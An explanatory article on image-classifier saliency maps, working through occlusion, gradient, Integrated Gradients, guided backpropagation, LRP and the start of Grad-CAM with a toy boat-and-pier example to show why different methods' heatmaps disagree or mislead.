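# Saliency Maps for Image Classifiers and Why They Mislead

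## What is a saliency map supposed to tell us?

A saliency map is an image-sized grid of numbers that scores each pixel or region of a picture by its importance to a model's output. Software usually draws the grid as a heatmap over the picture, with the highest scores in the brightest colours. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes these overlays as the most common way to explain a model's decision by marking regions of the image.

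Suppose an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, labels a photograph of a boat moored at a pier "boat". The heatmap for that label is faint over the hull and bright along the pier. The classifier may recognise boats by the piers next to them, but whether the heatmap supports that conclusion depends on what the numbers behind the colours measure. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, find no consensus on what saliency maps are for.

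### Classifiers, scores and gradients

An image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of numbers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network whose input is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers in all, and whose output is a probability for each of 1,000 classes. The network computes these probabilities through layers of arithmetic whose settings, called weights, come from training. The training procedure used 1.3 million labelled photographs and adjusted the weights until the outputs matched the labels. A label such as "boat" applies to the whole photograph and does not indicate which pixels show the boat.

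Such a network computes a score, or logit, for each class, and its last step turns these scores into probabilities. If S_c is the score for class c, the probability of that class is exp(S_c) divided by the sum of exp(S_k) over all classes k. A class's probability can therefore change even when its own score does not. For example, if there are only two classes and the scores are 5 for "boat" and 3 for "car", the probability of "boat" is 88 per cent. If the car score falls to 1, the probability of "boat" rises to 98 per cent. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the score rather than the probability to synthesise pictures typical of a class. The paper also built its saliency maps from the score.

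The gradient is the rate at which the class score changes when each pixel changes slightly. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the boat score by 0.002, the gradient at that pixel is 0.2. If the score falls, the gradient is negative. A colour picture has one gradient value for each colour value of each pixel. Backpropagation, which is also used to compute weight adjustments in training, computes all of them in a single backward pass through the network.

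### Covering part of the picture

The simplest way to make a saliency map needs no gradients. Cover a patch of the photograph with a grey square, run the classifier again, and write down how far the score for "boat" has fallen. Move the square along and repeat until it has visited the whole picture. The importance of a patch is then

S(original picture) − S(picture with the patch covered),

and the grid of these differences is an occlusion map. Zeiler and Fergus introduced the technique, tracking the probability of the correct class instead of the score, to settle something very like the pier question: whether a classifier locates the object or just uses what surrounds it. In one of their photographs a Pomeranian appears with a ball. When the square hid the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top label became "tennis ball". They concluded that the model was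 locating objects, though they displayed only three photographs in support.

Every number in an occlusion map comes from the model's actual behavior, but the method requires many runs. Tiling a 224-pixel square with 16-pixel patches takes 196 runs, and going pixel by pixel takes 50,176. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, wrote that methods in this family can take hours for a single image. Hardware has improved since, but Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, still needed 44.9 seconds per occlusion map for a detector of AI-generated review photographs.

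Patch size is the more awkward problem, since it affects the result as well as the amount of computation. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the map focused on the main subject only when the patches were large. In Google PAIR's 2022 interactive article *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, a classifier recognised cats by a watermark in the corner of the photograph. Coarse boxes exposed this, but finer boxes did not, because hiding one small box left the rest of the watermark in view. The grey square used to cover pixels is also a new object in the scene. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that when the output drops, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the loss of the covered pixels or the disturbance introduced by covering them.

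Gradients avoid the repeated runs and the choice of patch, but they measure the effect of changing a pixel by a tiny amount, whereas occlusion measures the effect of removing a region.

### Three questions, one heatmap

People read the same heatmap as the answer to at least three questions: which pixels would affect the score if altered slightly, how much of the score each pixel accounts for, and which evidence the model needs to reach its label.

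The gradient measures how much the score changes when a pixel is nudged. Simonyan and colleagues describe the pixels with large gradients as those that need to change least to affect the score most. Ancona and colleagues use an investment example to distinguish this from dividing the score among the inputs. In their example, the capital after ten years is C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. An extra dollar adds 10 dollars to the final sum if it goes into x₂, but only 1.05 dollars if it goes into x₁. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into x₁ and 1,000 into x₂, then x₁ accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final sum and x₂ for only 10,000. So x₂ ranks first by gradient and x₁ ranks first by contribution, and both rankings are correct.

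An attribution is the importance score that a method gives to one pixel or region. For attributions to be shares of a class score, they need a baseline, which is a reference image, often all black, that stands for the absence of information. Many methods aim for completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the class score minus the score at the baseline. Gradients don't guarantee this. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives a one-variable example in which the output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, even though the variable accounts for the entire rise. Completeness alone also doesn't determine each pixel's share. Wang and colleagues note that with one total and an unknown share for every pixel, infinitely many divisions add up correctly, so a method needs further rules to pick one.

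A model can "need" features in two senses. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines a set of features as sufficient if keeping only that set preserves the output, and necessary if removing it leaves the output uninformative. A set can easily be one without being the other. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) searched for small sufficient sets in three standard classifiers, blacking out everything else, and found that about 4 per cent of the image was enough on average to keep the label. Keeping the label is a weak standard, since one washbasin kept its label with a confidence of only 0.04, against 0.6 for the full photograph. In another picture, restoring a few more of the original pixels changed the label from ladybug, which was correct, to newt, so a sufficient set can stop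 being sufficient when more of the real image is added.

A toy version of the boat photograph shows how far the answers can diverge. Let h be 1 if the hull is visible and 0 if not, let p be the same for the pier, and let the boat score be the smaller of 1 and h + p. Either region can carry the label alone. With both in view:

| Question | Hull | Pier |
|---|---|---|
| How much does a small nudge change the score? | 0 | 0 |
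| What share of the score does it get, if equal roles get equal shares? | ½ | ½ |
| Is it sufficient alone? | yes | yes |
| Is it necessary? | no | no |

An occlusion map that covers one region at a time would be blank here, because the uncovered region keeps the score at 1. Yet the score depends only on these two regions. A reader would be wrong to conclude from the blank map or the blank gradient that the pier played no part, or from the half share that the classifier needs the pier.

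Asking why a model answered "boat" is also ambiguous. Elisha and colleagues distinguish asking why a model answered "husky" from asking why it answered "husky" and not "shih-tzu", and most maps address only the first question. A pier might help to tell a boat from a lorry but not from a seaplane.

Saliency methods answer different questions, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting maps is correct usually means asking which assumptions one prefers. That seems right for methods that divide a score among parts of the image. It is less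 persuasive as a general rule, because "would the label stay the same without the pier?" has a definite answer once someone has specified what replaces the pier.

### Faithful and plausible

A saliency map is faithful if it shows what the model used, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg drew this distinction for natural language processing in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), before it was applied to heatmaps of photographs, and warned that researchers kept confusing the two.

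A saliency map for the watermark classifier can be faithful without being plausible. Google PAIR trained the classifier on photographs in which every cat came with a watermark, and it nearly always labeled cats without one as dogs. A heatmap that highlights the watermark in the corner of a cat picture is therefore accurate, but it looks wrong to anyone expecting it to highlight whiskers. An edge detector, a simple routine that traces sharp changes in brightness, can produce a map that is plausible without being faithful. Run on the boat photograph, it would pick out the hull and mast crisply without using the classifier at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that the output of some saliency methods is strikingly similar to that of an edge detector.

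A saliency map can highlight the right location without showing which feature the classifier uses there. Google PAIR also shows a classifier that relies on the animal's colour. Its heatmaps correctly highlight the face and body, where the colour is, but viewers have to guess why those areas matter and may well guess wrong, for example by picking the shape of the ears. Similarly, a map that highlights a hull doesn't show whether the classifier is responding to its outline or its white paint.

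Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this distinction that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. Someone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. People can only judge plausibility, and Ancona and colleagues had likewise complained that viewers of heatmaps favour methods whose output matches their expectations. The harm from confusing plausibility with faithfulness depends on who is reading the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who consults software that predicts reoffending and mistakes a persuasive but unfaithful explanation for a true account of how the software made its prediction.

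They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the model, so it is always possible to find an input where the explanation doesn't match what the model does. It is more useful to know how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. There is no agreed way to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can only test for it through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

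### Context, spurious correlations and shortcuts

The bright pier attracts attention because it is part of the context, which is everything in the image except the object the label names. Water, sky and quayside are context too. Whether using context is a mistake depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious when it links the label to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Such a correlation typically holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. It may come from the world, as with piers and boats or because waterbirds really do spend more time on water, or from how the pictures were collected, as with the watermarked cats or when one photographer signed all the waterbird shots.

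A shortcut is a decision rule that a model has learned from a spurious correlation in the data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, and gives the example of a classifier that recognizes cows on grass but misses a cow on a beach. The benchmark does not expose the rule because its test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, so they also show cows on grass. A boat classifier that relies on piers could likewise score well for years, until it was given a boat on a trailer or an empty pier. But the correlation alone does not prove that the model learned the shortcut, because a classifier trained on thousands of boats at piers can still recognize boats by their hulls.

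### Readings of a bright pier

The most obvious reading of the heatmap is that the classifier uses the pier as evidence for "boat", which would mean that the map is faithful and the model relies on a shortcut.

Another possibility is that the brightness comes from the method. A pier has many sharp edges from its repeating planks, posts and gaps, while the side of a hull may be smooth. If a method responds to edges much as an edge detector does, the pier will look bright on the map regardless of what the classifier has learned.

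The pier may also look bright in the map because some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's own value, and a pale pier in full sun has large pixel values. Adebayo and colleagues found that the structure of the picture can dominate the gradient in such products. The pier could also be a suppressor variable, which *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes as a feature that has no statistical relation to the target but improves predictions when included. Suppose the hull region gives a reading of b + z, where b is real evidence of a boat and z is haze, and the pier region gives a reading of z alone. A good classifier subtracts the pier reading from the hull reading to recover b. The pier then has a weight of −1 in the calculation, though it is no more common beside boats than anywhere else. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024)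 reports that various popular attribution methods systematically give such features non-zero importance. Someone who concluded from the bright pier that piers go with boats would be wrong about the data, even though the classifier does use those pixels.

These readings can be true at the same time. A classifier may rely slightly on the pier while the method greatly exaggerates the pier's edges, and the heatmap alone doesn't show how much of the brightness comes from each.

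## How do gradient methods assign importance to pixels?

Gradient methods run a classifier forwards on a photograph and then work backwards from the class score to the pixels. The methods differ mainly in what they pass back through each layer and in which pictures they evaluate. Each can be worked through by hand on a two-input model of the boat photograph.

### A boat score that levels off

Let b be the amount of boat evidence in the picture and p the amount of pier evidence, with 0 for a region that is absent and 1 for one in plain view. The boat score is

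s(b, p) = 1 − ReLU(1 − b − p).

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The convolutional networks in this section apply it after most layers of weights. The earlier toy score, the smaller of 1 and the total evidence b + p, can be written as a tiny network using ReLU. The score equals b + p while that sum is below 1 and stays at 1 above that.

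In the photograph b = p = 1, so the score is 1. As before, both gradients are 0 and removing either region alone doesn't change the score, but removing both drops it to 0. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses essentially this network to show that gradients and single removals can both miss inputs that matter.

This example combines saturation and redundancy. Saturation means that the score has levelled off, so small changes to the image no longer affect it. Redundancy means that either region is enough without the other. Saturation can occur alone. With a very conspicuous hull and no pier (b = 2, p = 0), the gradients are still 0, but removing the hull drops the score from 1 to 0, so an occlusion map would find the hull that a gradient map misses. If the pier is also visible, occluding one region at a time fails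 too, because the other region keeps the score high.

### The plain gradient

Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank the pixels of a given photograph by their influence on a class score, without the repeated runs that occlusion needs. They started from a linear classifier, S(I) = wᵀI + b, where I is the image as one long list of numbers, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is here a constant. In such a model the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular photograph I₀ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradients:

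w = ∂S/∂I, evaluated at I₀.

A colour pixel has three gradients, but the map has one number per pixel, so Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value. Gradients of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 for red, green and blue give the pixel a saliency of 0.5. Adding the gradients would give −0.2.

The user has to decide whether to keep the sign of each gradient. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that signed values suit handwritten digits, which are always white on black, whereas absolute values gave clearer pictures for ordinary photographs. A dark ball on a bright background produces negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones, though both are equally good evidence of a ball. Without the sign, as Ancona and colleagues point out, the map can no longer separate evidence for the class from evidence against it. A few pixels usually have far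 larger gradients than the rest, so the map may come out almost entirely black unless the software caps these values, for instance at the 99th percentile.

Simonyan and colleagues expected pixels with large gradients to lie on the object, and tested this in a 2013 competition for locating objects. They fed the most salient 5 per cent of pixels to a program that grows a region of similar colour, and drew a box around the result. The correct box was missing from their five guesses for 46.4 per cent of test images, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner, which was trained on marked boxes. Their own network was trained only on labels, so its gradients carry information about where objects are. But the region-growing step contributed to this result, and a method with this average error across 1,000 classes could still highlight the pier in many boat pictures.

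### Gradient times input

Multiplying each gradient by the value of its pixel gives

attribution of pixel i = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ.

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) found in *Not Just A Black Box* that multiplying each pixel's gradient by its value substantially improved the plain maps. They interpreted the product as an estimate of how far the score would fall if the pixel went to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant. That assumption holds exactly in a linear model. It also holds in the toy model while the evidence is weak. At b = 0.3 and p = 0.2, both gradients are 1, so the attributions are 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to the score of 0.5.

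Multiplying the gradient by the input still fails where the score saturates, or levels off. At b = 0.5 and p = 0.49, the attributions are 0.5 and 0.49. Raising p to 0.51 increases the score from 0.99 to 1, but both attributions drop to 0. They are also 0 in the full photograph.

The method's map depends on which colour the software encodes as zero. If black is 0, black pixels can never appear on the map. In an example from Smilkov and colleagues, a classifier correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, but the map will never highlight the ball. A black hull would also vanish, leaving a pale pier as the brightest thing in view. Many networks, however, first subtract the average training image from each photograph, as Zeiler and Fergus did. Zero then stands for the average colour at each position, so pixels close to that average vanish instead of black ones. Readers who don't know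 how the software prepared the image can't tell which pixels were bound to be dark on the map.

### Why raw gradients look noisy

On real photographs, a plain gradient map tends to look like static, with bright specks scattered over both object and background. Smilkov and colleagues allow that these scattered pixels could be central to the network's decision, but they proposed that the specks instead arise because the gradient fluctuates erratically under very small changes to the input.

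The toy model shows how this can happen. Its gradient is 1 on one side of the line b + p = 1 and 0 on the other. A deep network contains many ReLUs, each of which switches on or off at some boundary, and ordinary training does not make the gradient vary smoothly across these boundaries. To check this on a real classifier, Smilkov and colleagues gradually changed a photograph's pixel values by a tiny amount in a random direction and recorded the gradient at a single pixel along the way. The first and last images looked identical to a person, and the classifier labelled every image in between correctly, but the gradient for each colour varied widely.

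If the value at one exact point is that arbitrary, an average over the neighbourhood should be more informative. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the photograph, computes the gradient map, repeats this n times and averages:

smoothed map = (1/n) · Σ M(x + noiseₖ), for k = 1 to n,

where M is the gradient map and the noise for each pixel comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The user chooses σ and n. Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values usually worked well, and that maps changed little beyond 50 samples. The same averaging works on top of other gradient methods.

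In the toy model, the plain gradient drops from 1 to 0 at the line where the score flattens. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.2 makes this change gradual, giving an averaged gradient of about 0.51 just below the line and 0.49 just above it. But SmoothGrad was designed to reduce noise, and it does not fix saturation. In the full photograph, the score is so far into its flat part that almost no noisy copies leave it, and each region receives about 0.0002.

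It is harder to say whether the smoother map is also more accurate. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and judged the SmoothGrad maps more coherent than the plain ones, but they had no ground truth, so the result shows only that the maps look more plausible. They also left open the possibility that noise simply affects some textures more than others. Wang and colleagues describe a different hypothesis from Kim and colleagues, that the specks come from irrelevant features that happen to activate ReLUs. RectGrad, the method Kim and colleagues propose, therefore passes a signal back only through units whose importance exceeds a threshold. SmoothGrad also adds some noise of its own. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that many noisy copies contain pixel values darker than black or brighter than white, and puts the resulting share of noise at up to 12.62 per cent.

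### Integrated Gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* addresses saturation directly. If the gradient is 0 at the photograph because the score has levelled off, it must have been something else earlier, when the score was still rising. So start from a baseline image x′, fade the photograph in gradually, and collect the gradients on the way:

attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

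As α goes from 0 to 1, the image changes from the baseline to the photograph. The integral is the average gradient along this path, and the factor in front is how much the pixel's value changes.

For the toy photograph with a baseline of b = p = 0, the path passes through the points (α, α). Both gradients are 1 until α reaches one half and 0 afterwards, so each averages 0.5 along the path. The hull and the pier therefore get 0.5 each, which adds up to 1, as completeness requires. Completeness holds in general because adding up every small change along a path gives the total change.

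A computer approximates the integral with a sum over m steps. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total to within 5 per cent of the correct value. In the toy model, 20 steps give each region 0.45, for a total of 0.9, and 300 steps bring the total to 0.993. The user can check the total against completeness and add steps if it falls well short, but this check covers only the arithmetic.

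A different path can divide the same total differently. If the hull fades in completely before the pier begins to, the score climbs from 0 to 1 during the first stage and stays there during the second, so the hull gets 1 and the pier gets 0. If the pier fades in first, it gets 1 and the hull gets 0. Both results are complete. The paper defends the straight path by symmetry. If swapping two inputs never changes the score, and they have the same values in both the photograph and the baseline, they should get equal shares. The paper claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only path method with this property, but later work found counterexamples to its uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) replaces them with theorems that each show the method is the only one in some class to meet a different list of requirements. The theorem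 for monotone paths, for example, requires symmetry and a condition on how attributions behave when the units of an input change. These theorems justify the method to someone who already accepts the requirements, but none of them addresses what happens when the pier is removed from the picture.

Under the equal split, the hull's share also depends on whether the pier is in the image. The hull gets 1 without the pier and 0.5 with it, even though the hull looks the same and is still sufficient for the full score.

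DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, gets a similar result in a single backward pass. It replaces the gradient at each ReLU with the ReLU's average slope between its inputs for the baseline and the photograph. In the toy model the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 while its output goes from 1 to 0, so the slope is 0.5, and each region again receives 0.5. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximates Integrated Gradients well, especially in simple networks.

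### What the baseline does to the map

The choice of baseline visibly affects the saliency map through the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Where a pixel has the same colour in the photograph and the baseline, this factor is 0, so the attribution is also 0, however the classifier uses that pixel. Black pixels therefore get zero attribution with a black baseline, as do white pixels with a white one.

Suppose that the hull is black and the pier is white, and that the classifier responds equally to both facts. Write h for the brightness of the hull and q for the brightness of the pier, each from 0 to 1, and let the score be ½(1 − h) + ½q. The photograph has h = 0 and q = 1, and scores 1. Integrated Gradients then gives:

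| Baseline | Score of the baseline | Hull | Pier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All black (h = 0, q = 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All white (h = 1, q = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mid-grey (h = 0.5, q = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Every row uses the same classifier and photograph, and every row satisfies completeness. The classifier responds to the black baseline as if it contained a dark hull, so fading from black to the photograph adds no evidence of a boat. A viewer of that row would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses the pier and not the boat.

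*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends checking that the baseline has a score near zero, and all three baselines here would fail that check. The baseline should also contain no signal. The paper notes that someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a scene without elephants to give it an elephant score of zero, but a map made with that baseline would reflect quirks of the altered picture. A black image contains no signal for many classes, and neither does an image of random noise. The paper prefers black partly for appearance, because edges come out cleaner.

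Sarpong and Commey list other baselines in use, including the average of the data, samples from the training set and a blurred copy of the photograph. Blurring may keep some of the context. If it removes the hull evidence but keeps half of the pier evidence, the toy baseline is b = 0, p = 0.5 with a score of 0.5, and Integrated Gradients gives ⅓ to the hull and ⅙ to the pier. The pier now looks half as important as the hull, whereas the zero baseline made them equal.

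Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje advise users to begin with the difference they want to explain, and for DNA sequences they averaged over several references. For the boat photograph, the most natural reference may be the same scene without the pier. The toy model gives both versions a score of 1, so there is no difference to divide among the pixels and the map is blank. The blank map correctly shows that adding the pier to this scene did not change the score, but it doesn't show whether the pier would matter in a scene without a hull.

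### Deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation

Zeiler and Fergus built Deconvnet, short for deconvolutional network, for a different purpose. They wanted to see which pattern in a photograph excites a particular unit in the middle of a classifier. Deconvnet keeps that unit's output, sets all others in its layer to zero, and repeats three operations until it reaches the pixels. The first, unpooling, reverses max pooling, in which the network keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. The forward run records the position of each maximum, called a switch, and unpooling puts the signal back there. The second, rectifying, sets negative values to zero. The third, filtering, takes the layer's filters, which are the small grids of weights it slides over its input, flips them vertically and horizontally, and applies them to the signal.

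The reconstructions could show that a unit was responding to an object's surroundings. The photograph patches that most strongly activated one fifth-layer unit seemed to have little in common, but their reconstructions highlighted the grass behind the objects.

Simonyan and colleagues showed that Deconvnet is almost the same computation as the gradient. The only difference lies in how the signal passes back through a ReLU. The gradient blocks it if the ReLU was off during the forward run. Deconvnet ignores the forward run and blocks the signal if the signal itself is negative. Guided Backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced, blocks it in either case. For a ReLU with forward input z and a returning signal r:

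| Forward input z | Returning signal r | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues needed the new rule because they had removed max pooling from their network. Without pooling, there are no switches to tie the reconstruction to the photograph, and Deconvnet failed to produce recognisable structure from the higher layers. The new rule instead ties the reconstruction to the photograph using the pattern of ReLUs that were on or off in the forward run, and its images were much sharper.

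Users of either method must choose a unit to start from, usually the class score for a saliency map. They have little else to set, which is convenient, but no setting fixes the problem caused by discarding negative signals. As Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge, neither method computes a true gradient. In the toy network, more hull or pier lowers the ReLU's input, and a lower ReLU output raises the score. The signal arriving at the ReLU is therefore −1, and both methods discard it. They give 0 to hull and pier not only in the full photograph but also at b = p = 0.2, where nothing is saturated and both true gradients are 1.

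Smilkov and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest maps of the methods they compared, but it tended to fail on pictures with a uniform background and was the weakest at telling apart two objects of different classes in the same photograph. The second weakness is more serious for a question about a boat and a pier, because a crisp outline of everything in the scene doesn't show which part belongs to the label. Randomisation tests can check whether such outlines depend on the trained weights at all.

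### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score back through the network without losing any of it. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), Bach, Binder and colleagues wanted to give each pixel a signed share of the score, positive if the pixel counts for the class and negative if it counts against it. They also wanted a method that did not need gradients, since some classifiers of the time contained steps with no usable gradient.

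Take a unit j that adds up contributions zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ from the units below it, plus a constant bⱼ called the bias, to reach a total zⱼ. If the unit holds relevance Rⱼ, the basic rule hands each lower unit a part in proportion to what it contributed:

relevance passed from j to i = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ.

Each lower unit adds up the relevance it receives from all the units above it, and the procedure repeats down to the pixels. Suppose a unit with relevance 1 and no bias received inputs of 3 from the hull and −2 from the pier. The inputs total 1, which equals the unit's relevance, so the hull gets a relevance of 3 and the pier gets −2.

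The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With 3 from the hull and −2.9 from the pier the total is only 0.1, and the shares are 30 and −29. The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator, with the same sign as the total:

(zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))) · Rⱼ.

With ε = 1, the shares become about 2.7 and −2.6. The drawback is that they now sum to 0.09 instead of 1, because the stabiliser absorbs the rest. A bias also absorbs relevance unless the user redistributes it.

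The alpha-beta rule avoids the stabiliser by treating positive and negative contributions separately:

(α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1,

where the plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative parts. For contributions of 3 and −2, setting α = 2 and β = 1 gives 2 to the hull and −1 to the pier. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives 1 to the hull and nothing to the pier, so evidence against the class disappears from the map. Readers who compare papers should watch the notation. Bach, Binder and colleagues add the two terms and require α + β = 1, whereas Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, subtract the second term and use α = 2 and β = 1. The second paper also tried the epsilon rule with ε at 1 and at 100.

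People often use different LRP rules in different layers. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies the epsilon rule with ε = 1 in the final, fully connected layer of its tissue-image classifiers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below. LRP is therefore a family of methods, and a heatmap labelled only "LRP" omits the settings that produced it.

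Although LRP has a different starting point, it is sometimes equivalent to a gradient method. When the basic rule is applied to two successive layers, the activation of the middle unit appears in the denominator of one fraction and the numerator of the next, so it cancels. Repeating this through the whole network leaves the input multiplied by a product of weights, which in a ReLU network is the gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) and Ancona and colleagues both prove that the epsilon rule with a negligible ε equals gradient times input when every non-linear step is a ReLU and the denominators include the biases. This equivalence fails for some other activation functions, such as the sigmoid, and Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule gave no meaningful maps in those cases.

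The equivalence holds in the toy model. In the full photograph, the ReLU outputs 0 and the score of 1 comes entirely from the constant term, so the bias is assigned all the relevance and the hull and pier get 0. The alpha-beta rule is not equivalent to gradient times input and can give different results.

### Products and vision transformers

A vision transformer splits the image into patches and combines them by attention, which computes each patch's new representation as a weighted sum of values from all patches. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients work on transformers without modification because they need only a backward pass. Relevance methods must be extended, because their rules above cover sums of inputs with fixed weights, while in attention both the weights and the values they multiply depend on the image.

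Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 to give 2. Gradient times input assigns 2 each to the weight and the value, so the attributions add up to 4, twice the output. One fix is to treat the attention weight as a constant, so that the value receives the full 2. Another is to split the product evenly, giving 1 to each. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT already included an even split for products, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same result. Layer normalisation, which divides a representation by a measure of its own spread, requires a similar choice.

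The choice affects what a map can show about context. A pier patch may contribute little value of its own but change how much attention the hull patch receives. A rule that holds attention weights constant sends no relevance back through them, so the pier may stay dark even though it influenced the score. An even split sends some relevance back, but the half it assigns to the attention weights is arbitrary.

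### Same score, different maps

For the photograph with b = p = 1, the methods disagree about both regions although each has followed its own formula correctly. Some disagree even with themselves. The toy score can also take the form

s(b, p) = ReLU(b + p) − ReLU(b + p − 1),

which gives the same result as the first formula for any amounts of evidence from zero upwards. Hull and pier have equal roles, so one number per method is enough:

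| Method | Share of each region, first formula | Share of each region, second formula |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.2 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Deconvnet | 0 | 1 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0 | 1 |
| LRP, epsilon rule with negligible ε | 0 | 0 |
| LRP, α = 1 and β = 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the second form, a signal of +1 returns to the first ReLU and −1 to the second. The true gradient is their sum, 0, but Guided Backpropagation and Deconvnet discard the −1 and give 1. These methods lack a property that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls implementation invariance, which requires that two networks with identical outputs for every input get identical attributions. LRP and DeepLIFT lack it too, and the paper gives a similar pair of networks for which each method produces different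 attributions. The requirement is reasonable for someone who asks how the score depends on the picture. Someone who wants to know how a particular network computed the score might accept a method that violates it, but could not then read the map as a description of how the score depends on the picture.

The 0 and 0.5 differ for another reason: gradient methods measure the score's slope at the photograph, where the score is flat, while Integrated Gradients accounts for the score's whole rise from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey trace such conflicts to five choices that a method may leave unstated: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference to compare with, which path to follow, how to perturb the input, and which quantity to conserve when working backward through the network. In the toy model, changing only the path moved the pier's share from 0 to 1.

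Choosing a reference still doesn't determine how much credit each region gets. For example, a classifier that needs both a hull and a pier might have a score equal to the smaller of b and p, and a photograph might have b = 1 and p = 3. Starting from zero, Integrated Gradients credits the hull with the entire score, because b stays below p along the straight path to the photograph. Shapley–Shubik, a rule from economics, averages over the two orders in which the regions could appear and gives each of them one half. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* discusses this function and calls a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. But removing the pier drops the score from 1 to 0, and Integrated Gradients still gives the pier a share of 0, even though it gave 0.5 to the pier in the first toy model, which the classifier could do without.

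## How does Grad-CAM make a heatmap, and when does it mark unused regions?

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, also works backwards from the class score, but it stops at a late layer instead of continuing to the pixels. It scores the cells of a coarse grid and then stretches the grid over the photograph. The result is a smooth blob, which is less noisy than a plain gradient map.

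### Feature maps

As a filter slides over a convolutional layer's input, its responses form a grid called a feature map, or channel. Each cell in the grid holds a number called its activation. Pooling and filters that move several positions at a time shrink the grid, so for a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, the last convolutional layer typically has hundreds of channels, each with 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells. In the boat photograph, one channel might respond to the curve of a hull and another to planks.

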